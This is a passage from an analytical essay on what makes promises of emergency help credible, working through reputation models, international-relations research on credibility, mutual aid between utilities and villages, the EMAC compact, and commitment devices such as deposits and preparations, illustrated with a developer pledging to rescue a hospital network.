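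A refusal is far more revealing. If a reliable developer always helps, one refusal cuts μ to zero. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy, and they think this is much of why it is so powerful in their model. In practice, a reliable developer may sometimes be unable to help. If it fails in 5 per cent of hard crises, helping in one hard crisis raises μ from 0.5 to 0.90, and failing in the next cuts it to 0.35. Hospitals that allow for such failures judge the developer more fairly, but they also give an opportunist less reason to fear refusing.

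### What weakens the incentive

Crises may be too rare for reputation to motivate help. If the network's yearly risk were 0.02 instead of 0.2, protection would be worth about a tenth as much, but a rescue would still cost 10. With v at 0.3, F is only 1.2 and the developer refuses. Rare crises also give the developer few chances to build a record. Kreps and Wilson stress that the number of chances the chain has left to show its toughness matters, not the amount of time left. At one crisis every five years, the ten rounds in their example would take 50 years.

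The developer may also doubt that it will survive long enough to benefit from being trusted. If it has a chance q of still being in business a year later, F becomes δqv/(1 − δq). With δ at 0.8 and v at 3, F reaches the necessary 6 only if q is at least 0.83. A developer with a one-in-five chance of failing each year would therefore refuse even in an ordinary crisis. The risk of refusal is greatest in a correlated crisis, meaning one that strikes many recipients, or the promisor and the recipient, at the same time. An attack that disables the network and cripples the developer both raises C and lowers q.

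The developer might also make an excuse, claiming that its engineers were already busy elsewhere or that it could not safely give repair workers access to the model, and a hospital may have no way to check. If hospitals recognise a broken promise only half the time, F falls from 12 to 6. S + F is then 10, which equals the cost of helping in an ordinary crisis, so the developer is indifferent between helping and refusing.

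Hospitals can also blame a developer that did its best. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, give an example that fits a pledge of help well. In each round the developer earns 2 if it helps a hospital that relies on it, 3 if it lets that hospital down, and 1 if the hospital does not rely on it and the developer does not help. If hospitals could see what it did, a patient developer could average 2. But suppose they see only a result, which is good with probability p if the developer helped and q if it did not. (This q has nothing to do with survival.) However patient the developer is, it can then average at most

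2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the limit is 1.75. The missing 0.25 is lost in rounds when hospitals withdraw trust after a bad result even though the developer helped. Hospitals cannot forgive every bad result, because the developer would then have no reason to help.

This limit applies when hospitals know that they are dealing with an opportunist. If they think it may be reliable, a patient opportunist can do better, but Cripps and colleagues prove that the advantage does not last. Suppose an opportunist behaved exactly like a reliable developer in every crisis. Hospitals would learn nothing from the results, so a bad result would not reduce their trust, and the opportunist would have no reason to help. It must therefore sometimes do less than a reliable developer would. Hospitals that watch for long enough become practically certain that it is an opportunist, unless it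 has promised only what it would do anyway. If they could see every action directly, one lapse would expose it, and fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely.

How soon this happens depends on how often observers get new evidence. Suppose a reliable developer achieves good results in 90 per cent of crises and an opportunist that sometimes cuts corners achieves them in 80 per cent. If observers start out 91 per cent confident that the opportunist is reliable, their confidence would typically fall to 50 per cent after about 52 crises. With one crisis every five years, the network would need 260 years to reach that point on its own. An opportunist with 500 such customers would face 100 crises a year, so its reputation could fade in about six months if the hospitals pooled their results. For most crisis pledges, the effect described by the theorem is very far off, and a shortage of evidence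 is the more pressing problem.

An expected change of leadership can weaken the reason to help, but it doesn't always. An executive who expects to leave in two years, and who cares only about what trust brings in before then, values it at 3 × (0.8 + 0.64), or about 4.3. That is less than the gap of 6, so she will refuse to help. Helping would be worthwhile only if she expected to stay at least four more years. The economist David Kreps offered a way round this in a 1990 chapter. According to a 2016 summary, *Kreps (1990)*, he separated the identity that carries a reputation from the individuals behind it, so that the reputation can outlive them. An executive whose pay depends on the long-run value of the company's name has some reason to protect that value beyond her own time in the job.

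Turnover can even help a reputation last. Cripps and colleagues think that a lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing observers' doubts, and they cite models in which the long-lived player's type changes at random. A new chief executive renews these doubts. Hospitals can no longer be sure that the company is as unreliable as it used to be, so it can again gain by behaving well. For the same reason, a good company loses some of the credit that its previous leaders earned.

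### Does breaking one promise cost trust elsewhere?

F reached 12 only because hospitals with no part in the crisis reacted to it. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether outsiders react, though mostly over threats of war rather than promises of help. Statesmen have usually assumed that outsiders react. Lyndon Johnson said that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, no nation could have the same confidence in American promises again.

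Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, tested this belief on the crises of the 1930s in which Britain and France tried to appease Germany. He argues that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats while the balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany. Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*, quotes Press as saying that threats backed by power and interest will be believed "even if the country has bluffed in the past". Press also observes, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, that leaders take care to keep their own commitments because they think their enemies are watching, yet ignore their enemies' record when judging their enemies' threats.

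The political scientist Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argues that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. Henry (2020) explains in *What Allies Want* that, on this view, a state gets no credit from its allies for loyalty but does get blamed for disloyalty, although the blame does not always lead them to expect more disloyalty. A column from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) gives the example of a country that attributes the protection it receives to its own economic value to the protector. A rescued hospital might likewise conclude that the developer came for the fees it pays. If Mercer is right, even the hard rescue that should raise μ to 0.91 would hardly change it.

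In an article that Appel (2013) reposted in *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*, Mercer describes how Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, was certain in 1950 that his country's credibility was at stake in Korea. Mercer found that leaders in such crises did worry about their reputations but were often mistaken. European reactions to the Korean War were less simple than Acheson's fear suggests. Henry cites research showing that European allies at first welcomed the American decision to defend South Korea, but later feared that the Americans would exhaust themselves in an unimportant place or start a world war.

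Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that the sceptics are wrong to treat reputation and interests as separate. Observers cannot see how much a state cares about an issue, so they infer it partly from what the state has done before. A leader who says that the enemy has no real interest in a territory may have learnt this from the enemy's past retreats without mentioning them. They also think the sceptics look for reputation's effects too late. By the time a crisis breaks out, leaders have already absorbed the other side's record and are discussing newer information, such as troop movements. The record matters more beforehand, when a state decides whether to issue a challenge.

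Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Beforehand, the Argentine foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over colonial questions rather than fight. A historian who read only the papers from the crisis itself would find Argentine officials saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but would not learn where they got that idea.

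Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their view on 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. They gave a state a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and let the effect decline to nothing over ten years. They controlled for differences in power, distance, alliances and democracy, and for the number of disputes the state had recently been in. A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. A state with no military victory in ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

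Three further results bear on how far a reputation travels:

- When they left out challenges from the country to which the state had yielded, the increase in risk fell from over 100 per cent to about 60 per cent. Outsiders had noticed, but they reacted less strongly.
- A state that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant.
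- It made no measurable difference whether the leader who had yielded was still in power.

This is better evidence than a handful of crises can give, but states did not yield at random. A state may yield because it is weak in ways the data don't measure, and another state may then challenge it because of the same weakness. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo repeated the analysis within pairs of states to remove lasting differences between them. The effect remained, though a recent loss of strength could still produce it. Victories are harder to interpret because they show strength as well as resolve. In a later exchange in War on the Rocks, a critic agreed that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The claim the critic rejected is much stronger than anything Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found.

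Research on promises of help also suggests that reputation matters somewhat. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report findings that countries that honour alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than those that break their word. In the hospital example, those better terms would be part of v.

In his study of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Henry concludes that allies care less about loyalty as such than about whether a partner's interests match their own. American officials worried about seeming disloyal to the Nationalist government on Taiwan, but most other US allies feared a war and were urging them to make the Nationalists withdraw from disputed territories. Henry also imagines a state that has two allies under attack at once and can save only one. Each ally would want it to abandon the other. Hospitals waiting for the same few engineers would feel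 the same way, and one that lost out would not think better of the developer for keeping its word to someone else.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. In terms of the helping condition, leaders in Press's account look at the other side's stake and costs, and leaders in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's account infer part of that stake from past behaviour. So the lesson a hospital can draw from another customer's crisis depends on which term explains the developer's decision. If the developer rescued its largest customer, that is mostly evidence of a large S, and a small hospital can't count on the same treatment. If it refused to help a small customer in an ordinary attack, every other small customer should worry, even under a new chief executive, because their own S is just as low. The developer therefore has the strongest reputational reason to help when many similar customers are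 watching and can tell what it did.

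## Mutual aid as insurance between equals

Hospitals that buy a developer's promise of help can punish the developer for refusing only by no longer trusting it. Two parties that face the same kind of danger have a stronger sanction, because each can withhold its own help. A party that pays for its neighbour's rescue now keeps its claim to a rescue later, so the payment works like an insurance premium. The party that was let down can impose the penalty itself, even if no one else notices the refusal.

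Economists worked out this idea for farming villages, where households share food and money after bad harvests even though no court would make them. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, argues that a rich household has reason to give to one it cares nothing about, because it is sure to be poor again at some point and will then want help from a household that may be poor today.

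### The condition for helping a neighbour

Suppose two electric utilities in neighbouring regions each have a yearly chance of 0.1 of a storm that brings down their lines. If a storm strikes only one, the other can send repair crews, which costs the sender C and saves the recipient B. If storms strike both in the same year, neither can spare crews. Let q be the yearly chance that a given utility is struck and the other is not.

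A utility in this arrangement receives B with probability q each year and pays C with the same probability, so it gains q(B − C) a year on average. Suppose that after one refusal neither ever helps the other again. A utility that refuses saves C now and loses the average gain in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, it therefore helps if

C ≤ δq(B − C)/(1 − δ).

Let B be 30, C be 10 (both in millions of dollars) and δ be 0.9. If the storms are independent, q is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The average gain is then 1.8 a year and the right-hand side is 16.2, which exceeds C, so each utility sends its crews. In the helping condition, F is 16.2, and the condition holds even if S, M and T are all zero. The arrangement is self-enforcing as long as δ is at least 0.85.

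The condition can fail even when help is worthwhile. With B still at 30, it would fail if every rescue cost more than about 13.4. If each rescue cost 14, for example, neither utility would help the other, even though a rescue would save the recipient more than twice that sum.

The parties also need to be roughly equal in their exposure. Suppose an inland utility is in trouble alone in 3 years out of 100, and its partner on the coast in 9. On average, the inland utility would receive help worth 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 a year and spend 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 a year helping its partner. It gains nothing by belonging, so it has no reason to pay for a rescue.

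### When the same storm strikes both

Suppose instead that the storms are correlated. Each utility still has a bad storm one year in ten, but six out of every ten of those storms strike both. The chance that a given utility is the only one hit falls from 0.09 to 0.04, and the right-hand side falls from 16.2 to 7.2. Aid fails because sending crews costs 10, which is more than 7.2.

Shared storms reduce aid in two ways. In years when both utilities are hit, neither can help the other. If shared storms are common enough, the arrangement also becomes worth too little to preserve, so a utility with idle crews won't help even when only the other is hit. With these figures, this happens once more than about 44 per cent of each utility's storms are shared.

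A utility choosing a mutual aid partner faces a trade-off. The nearest utility can send crews fastest, and its engineers probably know the equipment, but the same storm could hit both. Organisations that run the same software, including rival AI developers, have a similar problem because one cyberattack could hit them all.

Greater danger can strengthen mutual aid up to a point. The economist Marcel Fafchamps observes that solidarity tends to emerge where nobody could be confident of surviving alone, and he quotes the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard's remark that scarcity, not sufficiency, makes people generous. In the formula, more frequent crises raise q, and more desperate ones raise B. But if the parties' risks are independent, q starts to fall once each party's yearly risk rises above one half, because the would-be helper is too often in trouble as well.

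### Partial help and informal loans

When full help would cost too much, a smaller amount may still be sustainable. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, worked out the best arrangement that two self-interested households with independent incomes can keep up, and where it falls short of full sharing. In the example of correlated storms, suppose a small crew costing 5 can repair the most important lines and save the recipient 20. The right-hand side is then 5.4, which is more than the crew costs, so the utilities would exchange small crews but not full ones. This depends on the first repairs being the most valuable. If a half-size crew saved only half as much as a full one, the right-hand side would be 3.6, and the utilities would not exchange even small crews.

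An exceptional disaster leads to a cap on help for a slightly different reason. If storms are again independent and ordinary rescues cost 10, membership is worth 16.2 to each utility, whatever has happened this year. If one utility then suffers a once-in-a-century storm and asks for help costing 40, the other will spend at most 16.2, because the larger need does not change its own future benefit from membership.

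Kocherlakota gives the exact condition for complete sharing when two households with equal prospects divide a fixed total income of 1. Let u(x) be the satisfaction a household gets from consuming x, let y be the highest income it can have, and let A be the total value, discounted to next period, of living on its own from then on. Equal sharing can last if

u(½)/(1 − δ) ≥ u(y) + δA.

The left-hand side is the value of receiving half the total forever. The right-hand side is the value of keeping a lucky income now and managing alone afterwards. In Kocherlakota's example, chance gives the whole income to one household each period, satisfaction is the square root of consumption, and δ is 0.5. The left-hand side is then about 1.41 and the right-hand side is 1.5, so equal sharing fails. It would need a δ of about 0.59. Kocherlakota also shows that households sustain full sharing more easily if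 they dislike risk more. The published article, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996), proves that sufficiently patient parties should end up sharing risk completely, while for less patient ones the best feasible arrangement always leaves some risk unshared.

Repayment can make the parties willing to give more help, even if no court enforces either the help or the repayment. In the correlated case, a utility would not give help costing 10 because membership was worth only 7.2 to it. Suppose the rescued utility is to pay back 4 the following year if neither utility has a storm that year. The chance of that is 0.86, so the repayment is worth about 3.1 to the helper today and reduces its net sacrifice to 6.9. Since this is less than 7.2, the helper will now send its crews. The rescued utility will repay as well, since 4 is less than the 7.2 it would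 lose by dropping out.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, show that under the best self-enforcing arrangement, a party that makes a real sacrifice today generally gets better terms afterwards. In their main example, two households each have a one-in-ten chance per period of losing half their income. When only one suffers the loss, the other gives it something, but not enough to make them equal. The unlucky household then pays back a steady amount each period until either household has another loss. If both lose income together, the repayments continue at half the rate. If only one does, the old debt lapses and that household receives a new "loan" of the usual size, whoever owed money before.

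The households in this example cannot sustain any help if their discount factor is below 0.855. Between 0.855 and 0.965 they share in part, and above 0.965 they eventually share everything. Without repayment, they would need a discount factor of about 0.92 to sustain any help. This figure comes from applying the condition for the utilities to very small gifts, assuming a dollar is worth twice as much to a household that has lost half its income. The loan element therefore matters most for parties that are only moderately patient.

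Villagers do make loans of this kind. Ligon and colleagues describe "quasi-credit", which is lending without written records or collateral, on the understanding that the lender may postpone or forgive the debt if the borrower has more bad luck. They cite studies that found loans serving as mutual insurance in northern Nigeria and the Philippines, among other places.

### Evidence from villages

The historian Deirdre McCloskey argued that medieval English peasants scattered their plots around the village, giving up about a tenth of their harvest, because they had no less wasteful protection against a local crop failure. In 1988 the economist Miles Kimball used her figures on crop yields to model "farmers' cooperatives" whose members helped one another only because they expected help in return. He calculated that such groups could have provided a good deal of insurance if their members discounted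 the future at plausible rates, but that they "could not enforce full sharing in very bad times".

Richardson (2005), in *The Prudent Village*, found these cooperatives in the village fraternities, religious associations that also helped members in trouble. Of 234 rural fraternities whose returns survive from a royal census of 1388, 34 reported helping members in need. The true share was probably higher, because many returns are fragments and a fraternity that admitted to collecting money risked being taxed.

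The fraternities' help was modest and came with conditions. At Kyllyngholm in Lincolnshire, every member gave a halfpenny if another lost an animal worth half a mark. Half a mark was 80 pence, so replacing the animal in full would have taken 160 contributors. Weekly payments averaged five and a half pence, enough to feed a family and little more. Several fraternities refused help to anyone who had fallen into poverty through gambling or other folly. These limits resemble the capped help in the theory, but reciprocity was not the only motive. Members also believed that charity would shorten their time in purgatory, a motive nearer to M than to F in the helping condition.

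Ligon and colleagues tested this more closely with six years of survey records from 106 households in three villages in southern India. A household's share of village consumption would not change with its share of village income if villagers shared risk completely, and would change one for one with it if they shared none. Consumption shares moved by 28 per cent of the change in income shares in Aurepalle, 12 per cent in Shirapur and 13 per cent in Kanzara, so these households were well protected from their own bad luck, though not fully.

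Ligon and colleagues then asked whether their model could reproduce this pattern. They fitted it in two ways:

- Fitted to year-to-year changes in consumption shares, the model predicted responses of about 13 per cent in all three villages. That is close to the truth in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. This version also predicted much more inequality between households than there was.
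- Fitted to the level of consumption, it matched the differences between households better. Its predictions had correlations with actual consumption of 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76, against 0.60, 0.57 and 0.69 for full sharing. But this version predicted almost no response to changes in income.

The evidence for the loan element is mixed. A simpler model without it fit consumption levels nearly as well, with correlations of 0.73, 0.59 and 0.75.

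The two fits also imply different reasons why households keep helping. In the fit to levels, a household that left the arrangement would suffer a direct penalty, such as disgrace in the village, equivalent to losing between 12 and 21 per cent of its consumption every year. In the fit to changes, that penalty was close to zero, and households kept helping almost entirely because of the prospect of future help. The Indian data are therefore much better evidence that insurance is incomplete and self-enforcing than of what enforces it. The model also leaves out savings, even though recorded income in these villages was far above consumption and a household with savings needs less help from its neighbours.

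Experiments suggest that self-interest does not fully explain mutual aid. Barrett, Nourani and colleagues, in *Altruism, Insurance, and Costly Solidarity Commitments*, gave randomly chosen households in rural Ghana cash every other month for a year, some of it in private and some in public. The results contradicted two central predictions of the self-interested models, and the researchers needed a model that included altruism and social pressure to share. Barr (2003), in *Risk Pooling, Commitment and Information*, had villagers form risk-sharing groups in an experiment. In four of the five villages where a comparison was possible, these groups significantly resembled people's existing networks. Utilities and governments lack such ties of family and friendship, so the village results may overstate how much they would help one another on reciprocity alone.

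### Who pays when crews cross a border

American utilities lend one another line crews after storms through regional mutual assistance groups. Each company decides for itself whether it can spare anyone. The usual agreements require the company that receives the crews to pay their wages and travel, and make it responsible for most claims arising from their work.

State governments send one another emergency workers and equipment through a more formal system, the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC). Each member has adopted the compact as state law, and the U.S. Congress consented to it in *104th Congress Public Law 321*. A state can receive help only after its governor has declared an emergency or disaster, according to *Emergency Management Assistance Compact*, the overview on EMAC's website. The state then lists what it needs and makes arrangements with states that can supply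 it.

Under Article IV of the EMAC text, a state asked for aid "shall take such action as is necessary" to provide it, but may keep back whatever it needs for its own reasonable protection. A reluctant government can use this exception to hold back aid, since it can usually point to some danger at home.

The duty to pay is much firmer. Once two states agree the terms of a deployment, they have a legally binding contract and the receiving state must reimburse the sender, according to NRT's *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact*. The home state pays first and is reimbursed later, at least for the National Guard troops described in Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Personnel and Hurricane Response Efforts*. Workers' compensation and liability provisions cover the people sent. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC)*,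 the liability protection applies only "in certain areas", and members recognise one another's professional licences. A visiting nurse or engineer can therefore start work without requalifying.

States use the system on a large scale. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, 44 states sent 6,284 people on 290 missions, according to *EMAC Committee* (2025), a presentation by the National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), the state emergency directors' organisation. A review commissioned by North Carolina Emergency Management counted this mutual aid among the successes of the response to Helene. States also use the system for wildfires. Oregon sent California $40 million worth of firefighting resources over two years, according to NEMA's *2024 Annual Forum Compiled Committee Reports* (2024).

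These figures are weak evidence for unenforced reciprocity, because reimbursement removes much of the sacrifice. If the utility that receives crews must later pay back 8 of the 10 they cost, the sender's net cost is 2, well below the 7.2 that membership is worth even when storms are correlated. The inland utility that had nothing to gain from the informal arrangement would now have a reason to join. Its average gain would be 0.48 a year, making membership worth about 4.3, more than the 2 it would have to sacrifice. Reimbursement may also help explain why so many states send help to the hurricane coast. Hurricanes have accounted for 64 per cent of EMAC's response since 2017, according to NEMA, and many of the states that send help will never need it for a hurricane themselves.

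Reimbursement can't make up for a shortage of help when a disaster strikes every state at once. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) works well for hurricanes partly because a storm that floods one region leaves most of the country with crews to spare. If a pandemic filled hospitals in every state, Article IV of the compact would allow each state to keep its nurses at home, and guaranteed reimbursement would not increase the number of nurses.

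## Making it costly to break the promise

Reimbursement makes American states more willing to help one another because it lowers the sender's cost of a rescue. A promisor can also change its own costs with a commitment device, a step taken before the crisis that raises the cost of refusing or lowers the cost of helping. The developer in the hospital example needs one only for severe crises. Its stake of 4 and the hospitals' trust, worth 12 to it, are together enough to cover an ordinary rescue costing 10, but they fall 24 short of the 40 that a severe rescue costs.

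### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can convince another state that he means what he says. He can tie his hands, by arranging to suffer later if he does not follow through, or sink costs, by spending money now on something like mobilising troops. The first idea goes back to Schelling's work in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make its threats to defend distant interests believable (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

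Tying hands adds to T in the helping condition, so it changes what the promisor wants to do when the crisis comes. A promisor that keeps its word loses nothing by tying its hands. Sunk money is gone whether or not the promisor helps, so it doesn't affect the helping condition and can change only what the recipient believes. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, calls tying hands commitment and sinking money signalling, and notes that scholars often confused the two before Fearon.

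Suppose hospitals' trust is worth 12 to a developer that plans to serve them permanently, but only 4 to one that plans to leave soon. If a developer publicly spends 5 on advertising its pledge, hospitals can infer that it plans to stay, because a developer about to leave would lose money by doing the same. The advertising shows hospitals that F is large but doesn't increase it, and the developer will still refuse to help in a severe crisis.

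In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. A developer that ties its hands similarly risks binding itself to a rescue that it would have been right to refuse.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the promisor bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does next. The two remaining combinations are instalment costs and reducible costs. A promisor incurs instalment costs later whatever it does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. It incurs reducible costs now but recovers some of them if it follows through. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, reduces its losses in a later war. In 1962, Khrushchev received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders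 to prepare for casualties, shortly before he proposed a settlement of the Cuban missile crisis.

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in 2017. They read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

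| Kind of cost | Example for a pledge of help | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Advertising the pledge | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | A long lease on an office near the hospitals | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | A fine for refusing | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | A deposit that the promisor gets back by helping | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. For the other kinds, a low cost did no better than none, perhaps because a half-hearted gesture suggests weak resolve. The comparison between kinds is less reliable than it looks, however, because the wording alone had a large effect. With the cost at zero, all four groups read about a threat backed by no cost, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. A threat with a low reducible cost was rated lower than a tied-hands threat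 with no cost. The experiment also measured how observers judged a threat of war, and a hospital's managers may judge a promise of help differently.

### Public anger as a penalty

The easiest way to make a promise harder to break is to make it in public, so that voters or customers will be angry if it is broken. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a threat and backing down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments inside opinion surveys to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs, and found them under a wide range of conditions. People who disapproved of a hypothetical leader's empty threat tended to mention his inconsistency, his damaged credibility or his incompetence, which is what the theory predicts.

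An audience cost can be too small to matter. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, observe that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. In the hospital example, if bad publicity cost the developer 5, it would still be 19 better off not helping in a severe crisis.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys, which may draw more attention to a broken threat than news coverage does. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, choosing cases where the theory should have been easy to confirm, and found almost no evidence of them. In the Suez crisis of 1956, their clearest example of an ultimatum, Britain backed down and the public did not punish the government. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for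 failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, where the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made a threat.

Anger at a broken promise is hard to separate from anger at the policy itself. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising letters to the French. Some observers thought this had made it hard for him to back down, but the public was already incensed and his cabinet was already pressing him to stand firm.

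If Snyder and Borghard are right, a developer that abandons a hospital will face much the same outrage whether or not it promised to help, so that outrage belongs in S. Shareholders who would rather keep the money are unlikely to punish a broken promise. But Snyder and Borghard's study covers only threats, and breaking a promise to a hospital may look worse than backing down from a threat of war. A 2025 survey experiment by Takei found that audience costs can make assurances credible too.

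### Closing the gap in a severe crisis

The developer can create more dependable penalties itself. Suppose it spends 12 in advance on training engineers in the network's systems, storing replacement equipment on site and setting up secure access to its model. It would have had to do this work during the rescue anyway, so the remaining cost in a severe crisis falls from 40 to 28. Suppose it also places 15 in escrow with an independent third party. The developer gets the money back if it keeps the pledge and loses it if it refuses, so T is 15.

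| Steps taken in advance | S + F + T | Remaining cost, C | Does the developer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 12 + 0 = 16 | 40 | No |
| Preparations only | 4 + 12 + 0 = 16 | 28 | No |
| Deposit only | 4 + 12 + 15 = 31 | 40 | No |
| Both | 4 + 12 + 15 = 31 | 28 | Yes |

Valuing trust at 12 means assuming that hospitals' confidence is worth 3 a year to the developer, net of the average cost of severe rescues.

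Preparations worth 24, or a deposit of 24, would also have closed the gap. The developer gets a deposit back if it keeps its word, but somebody has to decide whether it has. Preparations don't require that decision, because they make helping cheaper even if nobody could prove a refusal. But the developer never recovers the money it spent on them if no severe attack comes. The expense is easier to justify if the same engineers and equipment can serve many hospitals, provided an attacker does not hit them all at once.

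Visible preparations can still mislead. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilising troops both spends money that can't be recovered and ties a leader's hands by making victory more likely. In his model, unlike Fearon's, a leader may mobilise and still be bluffing. A hospital should therefore ask how much of the cost of a rescue its supplier has already paid, as well as whether it has a storeroom.

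In discussing how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two problems with deposits. If the promisor gets its money back on a fixed date, it can break its word the next day. If the deposit is never returned, few promisors will agree to it. Patell and Guest suggest using an asset that the owner can keep using, such as AI chips located in another country but accessible over a network. That country's government could seize or destroy the chips if the owner broke its promise.

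The same idea would suit the developer. With a discount factor of 0.8, locking up 15 in cash for a year without interest costs it 3, more than the 2 a year the network would pay for the pledge. Depositing computing equipment that the developer could keep using would cost it much less.

### Who decides that the promise is due

A deposit deters refusal only if refusing leads to its loss. Let r be the chance that others recognise a refusal as a breach. The developer then risks r times its future trust and r times its deposit, so with the preparations in place it helps if

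4 + r(12 + 15) ≥ 28,

which requires r to be at least 8/9. A developer that saw better than one chance in nine of getting away with it would refuse.

Snyder and Borghard list the excuses that leaders use to escape from threats, and most would also work for escaping a promise of help. The leader claims that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, that some token gesture has already fulfilled it, or that he will act later by other means. A promise can counter the first excuse by specifying what would trigger help. For example, the developer might promise to help whenever an attack stops half of the network's hospitals from opening patient records for twelve hours. This trigger leaves little to argue about, but it would exclude an attack on ventilators that did not affect the records.

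An outside party with the power to declare a crisis can cover cases that the drafters did not foresee. The party should be independent because the network would declare a crisis too readily and the developer would do so too rarely. The American states' compact lets the governor of the stricken state make the declaration, which is tolerable partly because that state pays the bill. Where the promisor pays, a better choice would be a national cybersecurity agency or an expert whose income depends on neither side. Whoever is chosen must avoid both missing broken promises and penalizing kept ones. If a developer can lose its deposit even after helping, it has less reason to help.

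Delivery reports guard against token gestures and promises to act later. A useful report lists every request, including those the developer turned down, with the date, what the developer had pledged, and what arrived and when. The hospital should confirm the entries, since the developer has an incentive to exaggerate its help, for example by counting a telephone call as a rescue. Such reports also raise F, because they let other hospitals tell a difficult rescue from an easy one.

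### Paying to arrange a promise

All these arrangements cost money to set up, and one party may pay for them while others benefit without contributing. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem using evolutionary game theory, a method for working out which behaviours spread when people copy whatever earns the most.

In their model, two players meet once, and each can help the other at a cost of C to the helper and a benefit of B to the recipient. A "proposer" offers a deal in which both promise to help, and pays ε to arrange it. A partner who accepts the deal but fails to help pays compensation, K. If the partner rejects the deal, the two do not play. Some players always help, and others reject every deal and never help. "Fakers" accept the deal and break it. "Free-riders" keep any deal that others arrange, but never pay to arrange one and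 never help without one.

Proposers hold their ground against another type if they earn more on average when half the players they meet are proposers and half are of that other type. When two proposers meet, either may be the one who pays, so each earns B − C − ε/2 on average. Against a free-rider a proposer earns B − C − ε. The free-rider earns B − C from a proposer and nothing from another free-rider. Proposers therefore do better if

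(B − C − ε/2) + (B − C − ε) > B − C, that is, if ε < 2(B − C)/3.

Against a faker, a proposer earns K − C − ε and the faker earns B − K. Two fakers earn nothing from each other. Proposers do better if

(B − C − ε/2) + (K − C − ε) > B − K, that is, if K > C + 3ε/4.

With the utilities' figures of 30 for B and 10 for C, proposers can spend up to 13.3 on arranging a deal. If a deal costs 4 to arrange, the compensation must exceed 13. A fine equal to the cost of helping is not enough, because the honest party has also paid to set up the deal. If a victim collects compensation only some of the time, the average it collects must exceed the same threshold.

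Proposers do much better if they insist on splitting the cost. The limit on ε then rises to 2(B − C), or 40 with these figures, because free-riders must either pay their share or go without a deal. But *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* finds that when proposers cannot tell in advance who will accept a deal, they need free-riders to help isolate defectors.

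Later models extend the idea to groups and institutions. In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024), a commitment takes effect only if enough members of a group join, and an institution divides its budget between fining those who break their word and rewarding those who keep it. A severe penalty is of little use if it deters everyone from promising, and according to *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021), getting parties to join matters as much as making them comply.

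Firms sometimes need to do different things. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) and *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) model firms choosing between a more and a less profitable technology. The firms agree in advance who will take which, and the one with the more profitable technology compensates the other. Two AI developers that both want to lead a well-publicised rescue could use the same arrangement, with the leader paying the other to do the routine repairs.

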